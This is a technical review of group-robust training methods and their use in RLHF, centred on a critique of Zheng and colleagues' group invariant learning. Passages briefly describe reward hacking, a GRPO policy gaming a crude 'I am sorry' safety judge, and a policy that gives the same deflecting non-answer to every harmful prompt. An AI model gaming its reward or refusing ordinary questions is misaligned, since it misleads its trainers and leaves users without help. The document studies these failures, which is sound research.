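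A model that uses only colour therefore scores 80% and 90% on the two groups in training, and one that uses only shape scores 75% on both. Both the average (85% against 75%) and the worst-group objective (80% against 75%) favour colour. No set of positive weights can favour shape, because colour gives higher accuracy in both groups. If accuracy counts as the return, the colour model has a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, so the variance penalty favours shape once λ exceeds 40. At λ = 40, the colour model's weights are −1.5 on the 90% group and 2.5 on the 80% group, so the negative weight removes the shortcut in this example.

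The word "extrapolation" refers to going outside the range that mixtures of the training groups can represent. In any such mixture, colour matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time. Weights of 8 and −7 give 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, which is the rate in the test data.

Krueger and colleagues measured test accuracies of 17.1% when training on average loss, 22.3% when training on worst-group loss and 68.7% with the variance penalty. A model trained on grey images, which can't use colour, reached 73.0%. They chose the settings partly using test data, which makes these gains look easier to obtain than they are.

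Krueger and colleagues also tried a worst case in which the weights may fall to $-a$ instead of stopping at zero, which gives the objective $(1+ma)\max_g L_g-a\sum_g L_g$. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, note that this family also includes the average, at $a=-1/m$, and the worst-group objective, at $a=0$. They connect positive values of $a$ to a penalty on the standard deviation of the losses. For two groups, the objective equals the average loss plus $(1+2a)$ times the standard deviation. The weights are then the same however small the gap between the two losses is, and they switch abruptly when the smaller loss becomes the larger. Under the variance penalty, the weights approach equality as the gap closes, which may be why Krueger and colleagues found that penalty more stable and effective.

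They proved that equal losses across groups can identify the true causes of an outcome in a linear system. For each input, the data must include at least three groups in which an outside change (an intervention) fixes that input at a different value. If a model has a wrong coefficient, its losses can be equal only if each fixed value solves a quadratic equation. The equation has at most two solutions, so with a third intervention the losses must differ. The proof assumes that the outcome is equally noisy for every input.

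### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues do not ask for equal losses. Their condition is that the same final classifier, applied to the features a model extracts, should be the best possible one in every group. Checking this exactly requires solving an optimisation problem inside another, so they use an approximation. They multiply the model's output $\Phi$ by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalise any group in which changing $w$ would lower the loss:

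$$\min_\Phi\sum_g\Big[L_g(\Phi)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_{w}L_g(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big],$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses only colour should be 80% confident in one training group and 90% confident in the other. No single $w$ suits both, so the penalty is positive. For a model that uses only shape, the right confidence is 75% in both groups, and the penalty can be zero. This method reached 66.9% test accuracy in Krueger and colleagues' comparison, close to the variance penalty.

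### Inferring the groups

All of these methods need group labels. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) infer labels from the mistakes of an ordinary model. They train a reference model on the average loss, freeze it, and divide the training examples into two groups to maximise the invariance penalty. They then train a new model from scratch, using these groups in either invariant risk minimisation or group DRO.

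If the reference model relies on a shortcut, the division tends to separate examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails. On Waterbirds, most landbirds on water and waterbirds on land fell into the same inferred group. For a large dataset of online comments, Creager and colleagues used a faster rule, which in practice separated the comments the reference model classified correctly from those it misclassified.

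| Dataset and measure | Average training | Inferred groups | Given groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

The first row uses invariant risk minimisation and the others use group DRO. Inferred groups did better than given ones on Colored MNIST, where the original groups differ only slightly in how reliable colour is. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CivilComments. The CivilComments comparison still used some labels, because Creager and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data.

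The method depends on the reference model having learned the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST below 10%, shape became more predictive than colour and ordinary training worked well. The inferred groups no longer isolated colour, and the method failed. On Waterbirds, partly trained reference models gave better groups, possibly because networks learn easy features such as background colour early.

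### Groups that differ in difficulty

Unequal performance need not come from a shortcut, since some tasks are harder than others. An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how far wrong the variance penalty can then go. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise of variance }1.$$

The two groups have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Predicting $Y$ by its cause, $X_1$, gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20, while predicting it by $X_2$ gives exactly 1 in both groups. The penalty therefore favours $X_2$, as does the average loss, although predictions from $X_2$ fail completely if something else changes $X_2$. Invariant risk minimisation handles this case better because the best coefficient on $X_1$ is 1 in both groups, while the best coefficient on $X_2$ alone is 0.95 in one group and 0.98 in the other.

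Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty treats an inherently noisy group the same as one the model has yet to learn, and that it can force equally bad predictions for every group. It performed poorly in their simulations when noise differed between groups. In language-model training, a policy might solve 95% of arithmetic problems and 60% of competition problems simply because competition problems are harder.

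One can subtract a baseline from each group's loss so that noisy groups do not dominate, as Arjovsky and colleagues discuss for the worst-group objective. In RLHF, the baseline could be the reference policy's mean return on the group. Subtracting it would also cancel any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for a prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. But the objective would then favour equal improvement across groups, and groups may differ in how much they can improve.

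*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) compares the groups on similar examples instead. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of easy examples and 30% of hard ones, whichever group they come from. A group with 80% easy examples then has an error rate of 14%, and a group with 20% easy examples has an error rate of 26%. The method weights each example by how common its kind is in the other group. The weighted error is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.064 for both groups, so the penalty is zero.

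Wong and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which some digits have noisier labels than others. When the groups also contained different mixtures of digits, the ordinary variance penalty was larger for a model using the digit than for one using colour. Test accuracy with that penalty was 67.4% when the groups had the same mixture and 58.2% when they did not. With the weighted penalty, it was 75.1% and 74.7%. But the weights should depend only on reliable features, and identifying those features is the original problem. Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating the weights and training the model, with no guarantee that the process converges.

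### Too few groups

A shortcut can also perform equally well in all the training groups. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model with some features whose relation to the label is the same in every group and others whose relation varies. In the linear case with unlimited data from each group, invariant risk minimisation finds the right solution if there are more groups than varying features. Otherwise, its solution relies on the varying features.

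In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that is nearly optimal under the penalised objective and almost indistinguishable from the right model on the training data. On test data far from all the training groups, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations are reversed. The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. They extend their results to variance penalties. A policy trained on three or four data groups could therefore perform equally well on all of them and still depend on patterns that fail elsewhere.

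### Large networks and regularisation

Group weights have no effect once a network fits every training example, because every group's loss is then close to zero. When Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks with standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. It became much more useful when they stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with an unusually strong penalty on large parameters (up to 10,000 times the default) or by ending training early.

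| Dataset and regularisation | Worst-group test accuracy: average training | Worst-group test accuracy: group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong parameter penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong parameter penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

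The parameter penalty alone made average training worse for the rare groups. A network that can't fit all the data gets the lowest average loss by making its errors on small groups. Average accuracy under group DRO was usually one to three percentage points lower than under average training with the same regularisation.

Small groups also generalised less well. In the regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by validation. This gives small groups more weight than their training losses alone would. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

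Invariant risk minimisation has a similar weakness. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that its penalty must be small whenever the training loss is small, whichever features the model uses. They replace the penalty with one that also accounts for its variance across groups. This raised mean test accuracy on four image datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%. Average training scored 48.4%, but nearly all of the advantage over it came from two datasets of artificially coloured images. On PACS, a dataset of photographs and drawings, average training scored 76.7% and the new method 75.9%.

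Other results on more natural data are just as close. Krueger and colleagues ran the variance penalty on four datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark suite that tests models on groups absent from training, and selected models using only data from the training groups. The penalty scored within a point of average training on every dataset. On Colored MNIST, the large gain reported earlier disappeared, with the penalty reaching 52.1% and average training 52.0%. Wong and colleagues tested five DomainBed datasets, three of which Krueger and colleagues had also used. Even with models selected using data from the test group, average training scored 62.0%, the variance penalty 61.0% and the weighted penalty 62.5%.

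Krueger and colleagues also tested the variance penalty in reinforcement learning, on two simulated robot tasks. They added misleading features to these tasks themselves, so the shortcut was artificial, as it was in Colored MNIST. Over ten runs, the penalty outperformed both training on the average loss and invariant risk minimisation. They had tuned the settings on a third task, not on the two they reported.

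## Group invariant policy learning

Krueger and colleagues tested their variance penalty on classifiers and simulated robots. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen et al., 2023; ICLR 2024) applies it to RLHF. A classifier infers the data groups during training, so nobody has to label them, and the inferred groups also determine the strength of the KL penalty. All of the paper's experiments use one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, which is small and old by current standards.

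Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary PPO makes quick gains on easy data and neglects the rest. Zheng's conference slides give an extreme case in which a user asks whether it is all right to bring a peanut butter sandwich to work when a colleague has a peanut allergy. The policy replies that it doesn't understand the question and asks the user to rephrase it. It has learned to give the same reply to every harmful prompt.

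### One round of training

As in PPO, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The critic also has a small classifier on its last layer, which estimates the probability $h_i$ that response $i$ belongs to the high-return group. There are two groups, so the probability that it belongs to the low-return group is $1-h_i$.

The same probability scales the response's KL penalty, and the score minus the penalty is the return $R_i$. Each group's mean return is an average weighted by membership:

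$$J_{\text{high}}=\frac{\sum_i h_iR_i}{\sum_i h_i},\qquad J_{\text{low}}=\frac{\sum_i (1-h_i)R_i}{\sum_i (1-h_i)},\qquad V=\tfrac14\,(J_{\text{high}}-J_{\text{low}})^2.$$

The policy then takes a step to increase its mean return minus $\lambda V$, with $\lambda = 0.01$ in the main experiments. The classifier takes a step to increase $V$, while the rest of the critic keeps learning to predict returns.

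As in group DRO, the learner trains against an adversary, but this adversary assigns responses to groups instead of weighting the groups. Creager and colleagues inferred groups only once, while Zheng and colleagues repeat the inference throughout training because the policy keeps producing new responses.

### What the classifier learns to sort

Suppose a batch has four responses with returns of 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

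| Division | Group means | Between-group variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2.5; 0.5 and 0 | 2.75 and 0.25 | 1.5625 |
| 3; 2.5, 0.5 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 0.5; 2.5 and 0 | 1.75 and 1.25 | 0.0625 |

Sorting by return gives the largest variance. If the classifier assigns each group with only 90% probability, the group means are 2.5 and 0.5 and the variance is 1, so more confident assignments also increase the variance. The classifier's objective does not favour groups that correspond to a topic, a level of difficulty or a population of users.

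The classifier has to predict the return from the prompt and the response. This should be easy here because Zheng and colleagues initialised the critic with the reward model's weights.

Some of the difference in returns between groups will be due to luck. If every prompt were equally hard, returns would still vary because the policy sometimes happens to write a better response. If those returns follow a normal distribution with variance 1, splitting them at the median gives group means about 0.8 above and below the average, and $V$ is about 0.64. The policy is then penalised even though it does equally well on every kind of prompt. Two responses to the same prompt can also land in different groups, and part of the penalty then falls on within-prompt reward variance, which Razin and colleagues showed a policy needs in order to learn quickly.

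The variance also does not account for group size. With returns of 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, splitting them into equal groups of (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) gives a variance of 0.56, but putting the 3 in its own group gives 1.78. A rare response with an extreme return can therefore make up a whole group. This could be useful if the extreme return comes from reward hacking, but the classifier cannot distinguish reward hacking from an excellent answer.

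The original argument for the variance penalty assumed that groups differ for some external reason, such as photographs being taken in two different countries. When a classifier can assign responses to groups by their return, the groups have equal returns only once nothing about a response predicts its return. The method therefore seems closer to penalising the overall spread of returns than to searching for invariant features.

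Work on classifiers raises similar doubts. *ZIN* (2022) also learns soft groups by maximising an invariance penalty, but it assigns them using additional information provided with each example. It criticises an earlier two-stage method for using groups that depend on a given model and have no theoretical guarantee. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* finds that existing methods of this kind are insufficient to stop classifiers from relying on spurious correlations.

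### How strong the variance penalty is

In the four-response example, the group means differ by 2.5. By the formula for gradient weights in the previous section, setting λ = 0.01 changes the weights only slightly, from 0.5 each to 0.4875 for the high-return group and 0.5125 for the other.

The formula in the paper may imply a much stronger penalty. It adds up a term for every token, the token's probability times the return remaining from that point, instead of counting each response's return once. With no discounting and most of the reward arriving at the end, the remaining return is nearly the same at every token. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the sum is about 80 times the return. The gap of 2.5 becomes 200, and at λ = 0.01 the weights are −0.5 and 1.5. Under this reading, the penalty pushes down the better group's return, and long responses count for more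 than short ones.

The code would show which version Zheng and colleagues ran, but the paper does not link to it. SourcePulse's *MOSS-RLHF* page describes a public RLHF repository, covering a stabilised form of PPO and some reward models, but does not mention group inference.

### The KL penalty

Zheng and colleagues replace the fixed KL penalty with

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,h(x,y)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

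where β = 0.05 and the penalty applies token by token. A response with a 0.9 probability of belonging to the high-return group has a coefficient of 0.045, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.005. The idea is to restrain the policy where it already scores well, since reward hacking is a danger there, and to let it explore where it scores badly. Whether the reward model can be trusted on hard prompts is a separate matter.

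The high-return group has a higher coefficient than the other group, but it never exceeds β. If the memberships average one half, the mean coefficient is 0.025, so the method both varies the coefficient and roughly halves it on average. Separating the effects of these two changes would require a PPO run with a fixed coefficient of 0.025, but the experiments include only 0.05 and zero.

Lowering the coefficients can raise the total penalty, because each response is scaled separately. In the earlier example with two responses, the reference gives each a probability of 50%, and the policy has moved to 90% for the better response and 10% for the worse one. The penalty depends on the log of a response's probability ratio, so it is positive for the response that has become more likely and negative for the other. With a fixed β of 0.05, the average penalty is 0.018. If the coefficient is instead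 0.045 for the better response and 0.005 for the worse one, the positive term shrinks slightly, the negative term almost disappears, and the average rises to 0.023. When the coefficients differ in this way, the average penalty is no longer a multiple of the KL divergence, and the formula for the optimal policy does not apply.

The scaled penalty also changes the returns from which the method measures $V$. If the responses in both groups have a divergence of 20 nats, the penalty subtracts 0.9 from the returns of the high-return group and 0.1 from those of the other, which narrows the gap by 0.8 without any change in the responses. Zheng and colleagues plot both rewards and returns for the two groups and show that their method narrows the gap. The reward plots are better evidence because the scaling does not directly affect rewards.

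### Results on familiar data

Zheng and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the base model. For dialogue, they fine-tuned it on 52,000 conversations users had shared online and took 161,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. For summarisation, they used 123,169 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and human comparisons of generated summaries.

They compared their policy with four others: the supervised fine-tuned model, PPO with no KL penalty, PPO with a fixed penalty of β = 0.05, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that the human comparisons can train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

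GPT-4 and human judges chose the better response in each pair or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the new method won minus the percentage it lost, so zero means it won and lost equally often.

| Opponent | Judge | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-4 | 39.1 | 31.9 | 68.0 |
| | Human | 40.1 | 26.4 | 60.0 |
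| PPO, no KL penalty | GPT-4 | 41.7 | 35.3 | 14.1 |
| | Human | 57.4 | 28.5 | 13.4 |
| PPO, fixed KL penalty | GPT-4 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| | Human | 12.9 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO | GPT-4 | 0.1 | 19.3 | 8.9 |
| | Human | 4.0 | 17.1 | 9.8 |

The method came out ahead in every comparison except GPT-4's evaluation against DPO on harmful prompts, where the two were level. Human and GPT-4 judgements mostly agreed. Many individual judgements were ties, including 63.8% of GPT-4's on helpful prompts against PPO with a fixed penalty.

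PPO without a KL penalty did badly in dialogue, where Zheng and colleagues say it became unstable and produced meaningless text. On summarisation, it lost to the new method by a slightly smaller margin than PPO with the fixed penalty did. The fixed penalty's coefficient, β = 0.05, may therefore have been too strong for summarisation, and a smaller fixed coefficient might have recovered part of the new method's advantage.

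GPT-4 was instructed to assess potential harm and consider any negative impact on the user and society. The summarisation prompt used the same wording, although harm is an odd criterion for a summary of a Reddit post. The human judges were asked to assess usefulness and quality as well as harm, so their agreement with GPT-4 on these tasks is reassuring. The later tests had no human judges and rely mainly on GPT-4.

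Zheng and colleagues also used a chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from an expected pattern, in this case equal thirds of wins, ties and losses. But two equally good policies need not tie a third of the time. If two identical policies met on 100 prompts and the result was 10 wins, 80 ties and 10 losses, the test statistic would be 98, which is highly significant. The p-values of 0.017 against PPO with a fixed penalty and 0.014 against DPO therefore do not show that the new method is better. A suitable test would exclude ties and compare wins with losses.

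The paper does not report how many pairs the judges compared. If they compared 100 pairs per task and half were ties, the margin of wins over losses would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, which would show how much the results depend on chance during training.

### Results on unfamiliar data

For unfamiliar harmful prompts, the team used PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. To test summarisation on unfamiliar text, they gave news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* to the policies trained on Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the responses in both tests.

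The new method lost to PPO without a KL penalty on 32.2% of Reddit posts but on only 12.8% of news articles. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to invariant learning, which they expect to produce policies that generalise better. The comparison can't rule out another explanation, that PPO without the penalty had drifted furthest from the reference model and performed worst on articles unlike its training data.

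The new method's win rate rose on unfamiliar data against most opponents, including PPO with a fixed penalty. It fell slightly on summaries against DPO and the supervised fine-tuned model. Ties became less common, so losses could have increased along with wins, and a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean a larger margin of wins over losses.

Some sample responses show what the judges rewarded. When asked for the easiest way to break into an empty house, the new policy said the question was not appropriate and invited another question. PPO with a fixed penalty described lock picks, and DPO discussed windows and locks before warning of the risks. The new policy's response is safer, though a judge looking for harm would also tend to prefer a short stock refusal. On a familiar type of question, about when to rob a Girl Scout cookie table, the new policy explained that stealing might be easier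 late at night, then advised against it.

### Ablations and settings

Zheng and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn to find out which matters, and also varied λ and the number of groups. Every margin below is relative to PPO with a fixed KL penalty.

| Version | Harmful | Helpful | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method (λ = 0.01, two groups) | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| No variance penalty | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
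| Fixed KL penalty | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| λ = 0.05 | 10.0 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| λ = 0.1 | 11.4 | 19.6 | 1.1 |
| λ = 1 | −9.5 | 10.4 | −9.6 |
| Three groups | 27.0 | 26.0 | 14.7 |
| Five groups | 27.1 | 23.3 | 10.6 |
| Ten groups | 31.4 | 23.7 | 7.3 |

The variance penalty improves results more than the scaled KL penalty does, and combining them gives a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. The scaled KL penalty alone gains at most 4.9 points. Even this small gain may not come from the grouping, since the penalty's average coefficient is probably about half that of the method it is compared with.

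Zheng and colleagues write that the method still outperforms PPO for λ between 0.01 and 0.1. On summaries, however, it won 28.9% of comparisons and lost 30.8% at λ = 0.05, and was barely ahead at λ = 0.1. The version without a variance penalty, equivalent to λ = 0, has a margin of 4.9 on summaries. The gain on summaries thus depends on a single value of λ, the smallest nonzero value in the sweep. The paper mentions no separate validation data for choosing λ, so the main results may partly reflect picking the best of four settings. The decline at λ = 1 could come from negative weights on the high-return group.

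The margin on summaries halves from 14.7 with three groups to 7.3 with ten, while the margin on harmful prompts rises by 4.4 points, although Zheng and colleagues report that the number of groups makes little difference beyond three. Changing the number of groups also changes the KL penalty, because only membership of the highest group counts towards it. If responses spread evenly over ten groups, the average coefficient is 0.005 instead of 0.025. The results on harmful prompts with three groups also contain an error, since the 46.6% wins, 22.8% ties and 19.6% losses add up to 89%. A tie rate of 33.8% would correct the total without changing the margin.

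The evidence for stability comes from training curves for the dialogue task. PPO's return rises and then declines, while the new method's keeps rising and then levels off. The policy also earns more reward at the same divergence with the scaled KL penalty than with a fixed one. Elsewhere in the paper, "PPO" means the version without a KL penalty. If it means that here too, a fixed penalty might have prevented the decline.

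Zheng and colleagues also plot the rewards of the trained policies on the training prompts. The rewards have a long tail under PPO and are close to normally distributed under the new method. The researchers take this as a sign that the new policy is not relying on shortcuts. But one would also expect this result from penalising groups that a classifier has sorted by return, whether or not the policy generalises better.

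### Just Train Twice

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) developed for classifiers without group labels. Just Train Twice first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a new model from scratch, repeating those examples several times in each epoch. The number of repetitions is tunable.

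Liu and colleagues tested it on four datasets. They chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data, which partly explains why ordinary training does better on Waterbirds in their experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues'.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO (with group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
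| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Its average accuracy was about 4 points below the best method's on each dataset.

It works because an early model's mistakes are concentrated in the groups where ordinary training gives low accuracy. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training examples but 19.1% of the mistakes. The particular examples matter little, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues replaced every mistake with a random example from the same group.

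Group labels are still necessary for choosing the settings. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both worse than ordinary training. But a small labelled set was enough, and the method still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 validation examples. Zheng and colleagues had no equivalent labelled set, and could not easily have had one, because their groups are defined only by the classifier.

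Liu and colleagues also tried updating the set of mistakes while the second model trained. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs, 86.8% every 30 epochs, 72.1% every 20 epochs and 77.1% every 10 epochs. They saw the same weakness in a related method that concentrates at each step on the examples with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, the examples it selected shifted back and forth, and at some points they included as little as 20% of the worst group.

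Zheng and colleagues' method revises its groups continually because a policy's responses change, and a fixed list of bad responses would go out of date. The prompts do not change, so a trainer could group those instead. Panaganti and colleagues, for example, bin prompts by the policy's recent success rate on each one and take steps to keep noise from moving prompts between bins.

Another safeguard is to use separate data for different steps. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains a model's features on one part of the data and its final layer on another. This compared favourably with group DRO and Just Train Twice. In RLHF, a trainer could use some of the responses to a prompt to assign it to a group and the others to measure the group's return, so that a response that scored well by chance would not affect both steps.

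### Other objectives with the same inferred groups

Zheng and colleagues put three other objectives into their framework, all using the groups from their own classifier. Their version of group DRO maximises the return of the worse group. Their version of Just Train Twice adds 0.01 times the worse group's return to the ordinary objective instead of training twice. The third objective uses the macro average, the mean of the group returns, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

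| Objective | Harmful | Helpful | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | 14.5 | 22.7 | 16.4 |
| Adapted Just Train Twice | 12.0 | 12.8 | 4.7 |
| Group DRO | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Macro average | −1.5 | −14.7 | −21.9 |

(These margins are again against PPO with a fixed KL penalty. The small change in the method's helpful margin, from 22.8, is a discrepancy in the published tables.)

Zheng and colleagues explain the last row by saying that the macro average permits large gaps between groups and so encourages reward hacking. But the objective they print is the ordinary return *minus* 0.01 times the macro average. The minus sign may be a typing error, and it hardly matters if the groups are equal in size, because the macro average then equals the ordinary average and the objective is either 99% or 101% of the ordinary return. If the groups are unequal, the macro term still changes the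 weight of each group by only 0.005.

It's hard to see how such a small term could produce a margin of −21.9. Without it, training would be either the fixed-penalty PPO used as the opponent, whose margin is zero by definition, or the version with only a scaled KL penalty, whose margin is 4.9. Perhaps the code differed from the formula, or perhaps separate runs of the same method can differ by 20 points. If runs do vary that much, most of the margins in the ablations could be due to chance. A similar doubt applies to the adapted Just Train Twice, which adds only 0.01 to one group's weight.

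### Later evidence

No independent replication of Zheng and colleagues' method appears to have been published. The closest test of its main component is in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which cites their paper. Wang and colleagues added a variance penalty to GRPO and trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a model twice the size of Zheng and colleagues'. They prepared several prompts for each underlying question, so they did not have to infer groups. Some prompts were in a form that a rule can check, such as multiple choice, and others were open-ended. A copy of the base model judged most of the open-ended answers during training, and GPT-4.1 scored them for the final results.

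| Accuracy | GRPO | With variance penalty | With anchored penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar prompts | 96.9% | 82.2% | 98.5% |
| Safety, unfamiliar prompts | 73.0% | 62.3% | 88.2% |
| Moral reasoning, familiar prompts | 75.4% | 58.2% | 85.5% |
| Moral reasoning, unfamiliar prompts | 62.7% | 53.1% | 80.7% |
| Mathematics, familiar prompts | 93.8% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| Mathematics, unfamiliar prompts | 82.3% | 83.2% | 88.5% |

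The variance penalty lowered accuracy on safety and moral reasoning, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. It also made the policy less consistent. The share of familiar safety questions that the policy got right in every version fell from 71.2% to 35.4%. In mathematics, where rules can check most answers, the penalty made little difference.

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to levelling down of the reliable, checkable answers. They prove that this can happen once λ exceeds 1 divided by the gap in mean reward, because the better group's weight then turns negative. Their safety rewards range from −2 to 3.75, so the gap is at most 5.75 and λ would have to be at least 0.17. Their anchored penalty has a coefficient of only 0.0008. If the variance penalty's coefficient was similar, something else must have caused the damage.

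The anchored penalty treats the mean reward on checkable prompts as a fixed target and adjusts only the rewards on open-ended prompts towards it. It raises those rewards if they fall below the target and lowers them if they are suspiciously far above it. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge of the open-ended safety answers with a crude rule that gave full marks for phrases such as "I am sorry". Ordinary GRPO and the anchored penalty both produced policies that satisfied the rule, but with a proper judge the GRPO policy did badly and the anchored one did well.

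These experiments differ from Zheng and colleagues' in the algorithm, tasks, groups and scoring, so they don't refute the earlier results. They show that a variance penalty can make a language model generalise worse, even when the groups are meaningful. The anchored version also needs some prompts with trustworthy rewards, and Zheng and colleagues' classifier, which learns from the reward model's own scores, does not supply any.

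*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, 2025) instead applies invariance to the reward model, to remove shortcuts before the policy can exploit them. The resulting reward models were more accurate on unfamiliar tasks, and the policies trained with them relied less on shortcuts.

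## Training on difficulty bins and task groups

Zheng and colleagues' classifier sorted responses by their scores, and its groups had no clear meaning outside the training run. Verifiable rewards make grouping simpler, because a trainer can count how often the policy solves each prompt or compare its accuracy on named tasks. Several research teams added such groups to GRPO in 2025 and 2026, but they disagree about which prompts should get more weight.

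### Difficulty bins

Panaganti and colleagues sort mathematics problems into ten bins during training. They sample eight responses to a problem and record whether at least one is correct. A moving average of these records estimates the problem's pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. The lowest bin holds problems with a pass@8 below 10%, and the highest holds those at 90% or above. A problem changes bin only when its average crosses a boundary by a set margin. This rule, called hysteresis, keeps problems from moving back and forth between bins by chance.

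The bins cover very unequal ranges of single-attempt success rates. If attempts are independent, a problem with success rate $p$ has a pass@8 of $1-(1-p)^8$. The lowest bin then covers success rates below 1.3%, while the highest covers those above 25% and so can include problems that the policy fails nearly three times out of four.

Prompt-GDRO, the first of the team's two methods, reweights the bins. Each bin's score is a moving average of its mean GRPO loss. The method multiplies the advantages of the bin's problems by $e^{0.65\times\text{score}}$, capped at 15. These are the exponential weights of a softened worst-group objective. Using the mean loss instead of the total keeps bins from dominating just because they are common.

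In the experiments, Panaganti and colleagues also divided each bin's loss by its share of the batch. If they used the mean loss, this overcorrects. For example, two bins with the same mean loss of 0.02 and shares of 50% and 2% would have scores of 0.04 and 1. Their multipliers would be 1.03 and 1.92, so the rarer bin would count almost twice as much even though it is no harder.

The multiplier scales a bin's advantages but not its KL term, so doubling the advantages changes the balance between the two as much as halving the KL coefficient β would. This hardly mattered here because β was only 0.001.

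### Moving responses to noisier bins

The other method, Rollout-GDRO, varies how many responses the policy generates for each problem, from 2 to 12. The mean stays at 4, so the total amount of sampling does not change. Extra responses reduce gradient variance most where the gradient is noisiest.

Let $q_b$ be bin $b$'s share of the batch, $v_b$ the gradient noise from a single response, and $n_b$ the number of responses per problem. Averaging $n_b$ responses divides the noise by $n_b$, so the task is to

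$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_b q_b\frac{v_b}{n_b}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_b q_b n_b=\bar n.$$

Attach a Lagrange multiplier μ to the budget and set the derivative with respect to $n_b$ to zero:

$$-q_b\frac{v_b}{n_b^2}+\mu q_b=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_b=\sqrt{\frac{v_b}{\mu}}.$$

The bin's share cancels. Choosing μ to meet the budget gives the square-root rule,

$$n_b=\bar n\,\frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j q_j\sqrt{v_j}},$$

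which statisticians know from stratified sampling as Neyman allocation.

Suppose two bins of equal size have noise of 1 and 9, and the budget averages 4 responses per problem. The square roots of the noise are 1 and 3, so the bins should get 2 and 6 responses per problem. This lowers the total noise from 1.25 under an equal split to 1.0. At this allocation, adding responses reduces noise at the same rate in both bins, since 1/2² = 9/6². Allocating responses in proportion to the noise itself would give the bins 0.8 and 7.2 responses per problem, and the total noise would be 1.25, the same as under an equal split.

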